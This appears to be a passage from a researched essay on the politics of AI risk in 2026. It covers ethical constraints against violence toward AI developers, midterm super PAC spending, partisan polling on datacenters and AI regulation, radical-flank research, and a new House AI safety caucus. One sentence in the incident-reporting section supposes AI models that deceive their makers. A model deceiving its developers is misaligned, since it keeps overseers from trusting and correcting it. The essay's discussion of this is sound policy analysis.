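Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations like the one for the pause. They say nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model of how a catastrophe would happen. They also believe that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no way to measure the harm of breaking that principle.

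The AI Futures Project calls this inconsistent, because Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, which nobody can model precisely either. The principle about freedom is strongest when people risk only their own lives or money. A developer whose AI might kill everyone is risking other people's lives, and letting that developer continue also depends on the controversial belief that the risk is small enough.

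Other moral limits concern the means people use. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, even though four more people would survive. Philosophers call a rule against such acts a constraint, because it forbids them even when they would produce a better result. Some treat constraints as absolute, while others think they can be broken when the stakes are high enough, for example if killing one person were the only way to save a million.

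Someone can expect a catastrophe and still oppose bombing a datacenter because they accept moral constraints on how to prevent it. A person with an absolute constraint against killing innocent people would reject a strike however high the risk of extinction. Someone who allows exceptions would want strong evidence that the danger was real, that the strike would end it, and that nothing less violent would work.

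People can also treat the objection to gambling with others' lives without their consent as a constraint. They could then want a complete ban on superintelligence, whatever benefits AI might bring, and still refuse to support airstrikes.

People may also reject violence because they don't trust anyone's forecast, including their own, enough to kill because of it. If fear of extinction justifies attacking a developer, then the belief that a halt will cause millions of sick people to die justifies attacking the inspectors who enforce it, since both attackers would be acting on sincere predictions that others dispute. Someone who rejects both attacks can still campaign for a halt and support enforcing it with inspections, limits on chips and sanctions.

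## How far do money, party loyalty and public opinion explain the divide?

People may also take a position on AI because they profit from it, their party holds it, or voters reward it. The US midterm elections of November 2026 offer a rough test of all three explanations. Technology donors spent heavily on opposite sides, many Democrats campaigned against datacenters that a Republican president supported, and pollsters asked voters what worried them.

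### Tech money on both sides

Most of the money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of these committees, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors.

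Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit related to the network, on condition that none of it went towards elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
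| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit, which describes both networks as promoters of AI that rely largely on tech money. Although they are rivals, both support some safeguards, including protections for children online, according to a press report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Neither network supported halting AI development.

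The two totals add up to about $117 million, but a tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million in House and Senate races. Some of the difference is spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent. But Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win anyway, so the difference doesn't show that it spent its money better. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been in safe seats and 39 of those had won, it could have lost six of the other eight races and still had 41 winners, or 85 percent.

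Those numbers are invented, but actual spending raises the same problem. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge analysed federal records for both networks and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

A win is also weak evidence of voters' views on AI if they never heard about the issue. Before the Republican primary in March, a branch of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas candidate for Congress. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but not AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination, but his voters were not choosing between two AI policies.

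The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. He lost even though Public First spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it.

In the South Carolina Senate race, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican, by Stan's count. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The state is heavily Republican, and her defeat was one of the year's biggest surprises, but Republicans lost many seats that night for reasons unrelated to AI. Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how Graham would have done without it.

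### What donors can buy without winning

Donors can also influence politicians whom their advertisements never target. White told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that a major aim of the super PACs is to send a message to other candidates who might support or oppose stricter rules. Making many members of Congress nervous could affect AI law much more than electing one new member.

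Evidence from 2026 suggests this threat had limits. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who won his primary after defying the White House, made AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future also did not win the loyalty of some candidates it helped. Byron Donalds won the Florida governorship and supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, has called for federal "guardrails".

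Money is probably more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Donors who want strict rules therefore need a broad coalition, while their opponents need only 41 senators. Even if the networks had equal influence over individual politicians, they could have very unequal influence over the law. But Leading the Future's donors can't get everything they want by blocking legislation, because the main AI bill in Congress would override some state laws.

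### Does financial interest explain belief?

Simple theories of financial self-interest don't explain why the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposing networks. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers, and strict rules for frontier models would impose similar costs on both. If companies only wanted to avoid those costs, Anthropic would oppose the rules, and if rules help established companies by keeping out newcomers, OpenAI's president would support them too.

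Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz may disagree about regulation because their financial interests differ. Anthropic presents itself as the cautious developer, so strict rules could improve its reputation and hurt less careful rivals. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many young companies, which may find it harder to pay for compliance. These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to invent after someone has taken a position. If Anthropic had opposed regulation, a critic could have attributed that to the cost of complying.

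The theory fits employees less well. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff protested heavily, according to NDTV Profit. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson says its nonprofit has received money from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. These employees, like the more than 1,200 who signed the July letter on slowing AI development, work for companies that strict rules would constrain.

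But signing a letter or complaining about a donation requires little sacrifice, and the letter asked only for tools that would make a later slowdown possible. Giving up shares or a salary would be better evidence that employees were acting against their interests. Researchers could also record people's risk estimates before they joined an AI company and again after they left. If the estimates fell when people received shares and rose when they sold them, financial interest would be a good explanation.

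Financial interest explains lobbying over particular rules much better than it explains views on extinction risk. A company can calculate what an audit or a second set of state reports would cost, and it has a reason to oppose a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals. It can't calculate the chance of human extinction in the same way, and its owners would die too. The owners might still persuade themselves that the risk is small because they want to keep developing AI, but that is a claim about their psychology, and campaign donations can't prove it.

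### Have voters sorted by party?

Tech Brew (2025) compared several surveys by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and reported that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. This gap had disappeared by June 2025, as AI became more prominent. Pew found then that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

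*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, tracks opinion during the election year. The centre surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number in June and July, and most people answered both times. The table shows the percentage of each party who agreed.

| View | Democrats, spring | Republicans, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, summer |
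|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new datacenters in their area | 57% | 39% | 69% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 80% | 58% |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 45% | 38% | 41% | 36% |

Democrats were more critical on every question, but the gaps did not widen. The samples for each party are too small to show whether the gaps really narrowed by two or three points, but the 15-point rise in Republican opposition to datacenters is too large to dismiss as chance.

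The share of Republicans who opposed a local datacenter grew from a minority to a majority in four months, even though President Trump strongly supported datacenter construction. This counts against the idea that voters simply follow their leaders. Party loyalty may still explain why Republican opposition remained lower than Democratic opposition. It also affected votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which most self-identified Republicans opposed a local datacenter but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

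Views of AI companies have split much more along party lines. Republicans and Democrats rated them about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats' views had become far less favourable and Republicans' more favourable, according to a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Pew found in 2025 that Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, perhaps because their party controlled the White House.

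The wording of a question can reverse the usual partisan gap. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters in March whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with little regulation or to impose strict rules that might let China take the lead. Forty-eight percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats said light regulation was riskier.

Neither party has a clear reputation on AI, so voters have fewer signals to follow. In an NBC News poll from early March, 33 percent of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI policy and another 24 percent saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reported that even after the election, about half of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate thought neither party could handle AI better.

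### Politicians moved towards the voters

Candidates divided by party more clearly than voters did. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won the Texas governorship after promising to stop approving datacenters until the state legislature passed protections. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). NDTV Profit counted dozens of Democrats who won on platforms opposed to the tech industry.

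But Republicans did not hold a fixed position against them. Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Greg Abbott, the Texas governor whom Hinojosa defeated, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but later said it would stop issuing new datacenter permits. Utah Senate president Stuart Adams lost his June Republican primary by 43 to 34 percent after promoting a huge AI campus near the Great Salt Lake. Many of his opponents feared the campus would use scarce water. Since Adams lost to another Republican, loyalty to the Democrats can't explain his defeat.

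Alliances across party lines were more common on the safety of frontier models. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed evaluating AI for nuclear-related risks, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who wants federal standards for AI. Leading the Future also backed candidates from both parties. These choices show that each network could find allies in both parties, but not how common each view is in Congress, because super PACs choose candidates for strategic reasons.

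### Electricity bills, jobs and catastrophe

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 76 percent opposed a datacenter in their community. Twenty-three percent called AI and datacenters a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor.

These figures overstate how decisive AI was. Voters could call several issues important, and AI came last of five, far behind government corruption (90 percent) and the cost of living (89 percent). When Echelon Insights (2026) made voters choose in June, only 1 percent named AI as their top issue and 3 percent as their second. The exit poll also combined AI and datacenters in one question, so voters worried about their water supply and voters worried about human extinction could give the same answer.

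In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), respondents explained their views of datacenters in their own words. The most common concern was environmental harm, mentioned by 28 percent. Another 15 percent mentioned effects on their quality of life, such as noise, and 10 percent mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and that figure includes worries well short of catastrophe.

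The Annenberg surveys also suggest that people distinguish between datacenters and AI. Opposition to local datacenters rose from 49 to 61 percent between spring and summer, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be chance. CBS did find that people who expect AI to do harm are more likely to oppose a datacenter, but something other than growing fear of AI must explain most of the rise in opposition.

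More people worry about AI's effect on jobs than on electricity bills. In the summer survey, 58 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. In spring, 38 percent expected a negative effect on household utility costs, and 26 percent weren't sure. Fewer people worry about their own work: in spring, 29 percent of all adults, or about four in ten of those with a job, were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

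Annenberg asked about 13 areas that AI might affect, including privacy, children's safety and the arts, but not about loss of control or extinction. Its figures don't show how many people fear a catastrophe. Blue Rose Research (2026) came closer by asking what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans. Only 17 percent thought this would be mostly beneficial. But someone who expects superintelligent AI to cause mass unemployment would also call it harmful, so the question doesn't measure fear of extinction either.

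The second Annenberg survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was also 52 percent in June 2026. Public concern was therefore widespread long before the election campaign, and neither survey can show whether the breach increased it.

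Catastrophic risk did come up in the campaign. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that tech leaders were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. But politicians who promise to stop a datacenter are mostly responding to local complaints. A better power supply or a quieter cooling system could satisfy many of those voters without making any AI model safer.

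Voters approved restrictions on datacenters in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but 21 of those measures were in Ohio. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that the measures ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. Places where opponents had already organised a ballot measure were also unlikely to be typical.

### Dispersion, polarisation or sorting?

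The clearest pattern among experts is that their views on the risk vary widely, even in broad surveys of machine learning researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its two opposing groups for their disagreement, so they aren't evidence of polarisation. Experts' views differ to some extent by profession, but the studies of their risk estimates didn't test whether they also differ by party.

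Politicians have only partly divided along party lines. Democrats have become the main opponents of datacenter construction, but Republicans have also turned against it under pressure from voters, and both parties are split over safety rules for frontier models. It is much harder to know whether politicians' private views have moved apart, because campaign promises reflect what they think voters want to hear.

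The public is not polarised on the questions Annenberg asked. In summer, the most common answer, given by 35 percent of adults, was that AI's good and bad effects on the country would be about equal. Only 8 percent expected a very positive effect and 21 percent a very negative one. Opinion on local datacenters is more intense but leans heavily against them, with 44 percent strongly opposed and 5 percent strongly in favour.

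Voters have divided only partly along party lines. Most Democrats and most Republicans now oppose a local datacenter and think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Both majorities are larger among Democrats.

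## What do extreme proposals do to the rest of the debate?

An extreme proposal can affect the debate about AI even if no government adopts it. A call for airstrikes on datacenters may make an audit law look reasonable, but it may also lead voters to see everyone who wants AI rules as a fanatic. Some researchers complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes.

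### Do radicals make moderates look reasonable?

The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates that its radicals cause. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about two activist groups. The researchers varied the first group's aims and methods separately, and within each experiment they gave everyone the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

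In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group, out of 100.

| First group's aim | First group is peaceful | First group uses radical methods |
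|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical methods raised support for the moderates by about four points on average, a small gain given that individual answers typically differed from the average by about 28 points. Radical aims made no significant difference to that support in either experiment. Both radical aims and radical methods made the radicals themselves less popular.

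Simpson and colleagues think the moderates gained support because they seemed less extreme by contrast, which made participants identify with them more. Participants read about one group right after the other, which made such a contrast likely. The researchers also warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were the same.

Most radicals in the AI debate have extreme aims but use peaceful methods. Yudkowsky wrote a magazine article, and MIRI drafted a treaty. If the experimental results apply here, neither the article nor the treaty will make an audit bill more popular. But the comparison isn't exact, because Yudkowsky's aim includes violence by governments, and no group in the experiments asked for anything similar.

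Some evidence also comes from real protests. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, blocked a motorway (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This study is more realistic than an online experiment but provides weaker evidence of cause, because something else, such as growing interest in climate news, could explain both changes. Just Stop Oil's protests were disruptive but not violent, so we can learn little from them about the effect of a firebomb.

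Other researchers have not found the same benefit. In the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, extreme protests did not help a more moderate group. They reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the protest, the more support fell. Simpson and colleagues had found no such fall. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments, with 485 and 455 people, and the results of the two differed.

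A campaigner for AI rules therefore can't count on radicals to help. A small gain in a moderate group's popularity would also be worth little if the policies it wants became less popular.

### Violent protest in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests affected US presidential elections between 1964 and 1972. He compared similar counties with and without nearby protests in the two years before an election. In a county that was 90 percent white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

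Counties near violent protests might have been moving away from the Democrats anyway, so Wasow also used the weather. Rain keeps people indoors, but a wet week in April shouldn't otherwise affect how people vote in November. He looked at rainfall in the week after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, when most of that month's unrest took place. Using rainfall to predict where unrest occurred, he estimated that the unrest reduced the Democratic vote by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in counties at least 90 percent white. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there was little unrest, had no clear relationship with the vote.

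Wasow thinks news coverage explains much of the difference. Nonviolent protests led to front-page stories about civil rights, while violent ones led to stories about riots and made the public more concerned about law and order. Attacks on AI companies could similarly change the subject from what the companies should do to how the police should protect them.

But Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's results to later unrest. Racial politics were very different in the 1960s, and the destruction was much greater. The comparison with AI is even looser, since Wasow counted 137 violent protests in April 1968 alone, whereas the attacks on AI targets in 2026 were few and mostly carried out by individuals or small groups.

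Opposition to local datacenters rose between the spring and summer Annenberg surveys, so Americans did not visibly turn against datacenter opponents after the two attacks on homes in April 2026. Nobody knows whether opposition would have risen more or less without the attacks.

Wasow's findings are compatible with those of Simpson and colleagues because the researchers measured different things. Violence could make a peaceful group look better by comparison and still lead voters to choose politicians who oppose the group's cause.

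### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. According to Bristow and colleagues, such critics worry that talk of extinction takes up regulators' and academics' time and funders' money. Some also think this talk helps AI companies recruit.

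*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on this question, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various kinds of harm. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were and how serious they would be.

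The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in the second, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

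This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. It also doesn't address the worry about regulators and funders, because money a foundation spends on one danger isn't available for another, even if people can worry about both.

Some bills suggest that lawmakers can deal with catastrophic risks and more immediate harms together. Illinois's SB 3261 and Utah's HB 286 each combined safety plans for catastrophic risks with protections for children. Other laws are narrower. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents, which won't help someone who loses a job offer because of biased software. Critics could fairly call this a misplaced priority, but that doesn't show that legislators would have passed a law against bias if nobody had mentioned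 extinction.

Warnings of extinction may also have less influence than both sides assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They think people become more concerned when they hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who want a treaty on superintelligence might do better to talk about these threats, though supporters attracted this way might want a different policy.

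### Guilt by association

Opponents of AI regulation have used the call for airstrikes to make a much larger group of people worried about AI look dangerous. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen listed airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war among the restrictions this group was demanding. He was attacking the case for AI restrictions in general, not a particular bill, but a reader could easily conclude that people who want safety tests will eventually want a war.

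A modest bill such as a disclosure rule gives no government the power to attack anything, and many of its supporters oppose even a pause. Opponents can still discredit it by arguing that it is a step towards bombing datacenters, because some people who share its supporters' fear of a catastrophe would bomb them.

It is hard to show that this association has ever defeated a bill. Governor Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 because it covered only the largest models. Some legislators may have been reluctant to side with people they considered extremists, but that is an inference. In September 2026, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. His attack dismissed moderate concerns along with extreme ones.

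Association has affected protest groups more directly. PauseAI had to distance itself from the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, who had reportedly called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on its forum, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The name refers to a fictional war against thinking machines. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a separate incident in which OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist from another group, Stop AI. PauseAI condemned violence in a statement then too.

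These incidents show that recruiting the public is risky, because an open group can't vet everyone who joins its forum. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues against building a popular movement for AI safety. But groups that avoid the public would have little influence on politicians who respond mainly to voters, and extremists could still claim to act for the same cause.

### How the liability shield helped its critics

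Extreme proposals from industry can also backfire. The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 was easy to criticize, and Anthropic backed a rival bill without one. The shield failed, and Illinois passed an audit law that OpenAI endorsed.

Those events are on record, but the claim that the shield helped the audit law pass is an inference. The shield's unpopularity may have made OpenAI more eager to support a stricter bill. Audits may also have seemed a minor burden to a company that had feared liability. But OpenAI had other reasons to change its position, including lawsuits over deaths, and the rival bill might have succeeded anyway.

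Some politicians now present themselves as the alternative to both extremes. In *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), Rep. George Whitesides complains that Washington too often treats AI policy as "a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether". His "targeted" rules sound more moderate beside those alternatives. This shows that at least one politician finds the contrast useful, but it doesn't show that the contrast wins votes.

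### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People can pass a law while still disagreeing about extinction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorised agreement" when people accept the same decision without agreeing on the principle behind it.

Incident reporting, for example, can draw support from people who don't accept each other's reasons for it. Someone who fears losing control of AI wants early warning of models that deceive their makers. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology wants evidence about which safeguards work. An insurer needs records to set premiums, and a careful company may want its rivals to admit their failures too.

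The table shows which measures have support from people with different aims. It gives examples rather than a count of each measure's supporters.

| Measure | Supporters include | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The AI Futures Project; Narayanan and Kapoor; Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group | Which incidents count |
| Outside audits | Anthropic and OpenAI; many safety advocates | Who chooses the auditor, and by what standard |
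| Whistleblower protection | MIRI researchers; Winter and Bullock; Narayanan and Kapoor | Which employees it covers |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Amodei; Leadership Now Project | The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release |
| Stricter liability | Senators Durbin and Hawley; Weil | Free-market critics say it would harm innovation |
| Preemption of state laws | CCIA; the White House | Opponents in both parties want to keep state laws |
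| International halt | MIRI | Amodei rejects it, and Trump rejects even a slowdown |

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, Saxena reported. These measures let development continue, so a person can support them without deciding whether it should, while a halt requires agreement on that question. Preemption is difficult because it takes power away from states that have already used it.

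People with opposite goals can support the same measure, such as limits on chip exports. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead over China, while supporters of a halt need to know where the world's chips are. In November the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic minority leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. If the restrictions become law, their supporters will still disagree about whether the United States should use its lead to race or to negotiate.

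Agreements of this kind can fail over the details. A rule that covers only accidents causing mass deaths or $1 billion in damage would satisfy few people who worry about everyday harms. A rule that covers every chatbot mistake might lose the companies' support. Someone who wants a halt may see audits as a first step, while a developer may hope they will make stricter laws unnecessary.

### The House caucus as a test

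Many of these disagreements exist within the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began in November 2026. Its 29 members, including three co-chairs, are 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. They include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act and its limits on state laws. Three of the Republicans come from Utah, where the White House helped to stop a safety bill earlier in 2026.

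*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls the number of Republicans in the caucus notable because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI. The July breach of Hugging Face gave members a shared reason to act. In September, ten representatives from both parties had already asked House leaders to take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency. According to FedScoop, they wrote that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to report.

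The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills and to bring in experts to brief members after serious incidents. Members agree that Congress should act, but the caucus's launch statement does not commit them to audits, mandatory reporting or any other specific rule.

The FRONTIER Act will test them sooner. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author and another caucus member, wants to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. That would address one of the fears behind calls for a slowdown while letting developers continue at their current pace. But her version would also let states keep stricter laws, and Obernolte had not accepted her changes by 1 December.

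Democrats will need Republican votes to pass any such bill over Trump's objections. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 Democrats in favour, the House override would need votes from 31 Republicans, nearly four times as many as the caucus had when it began.
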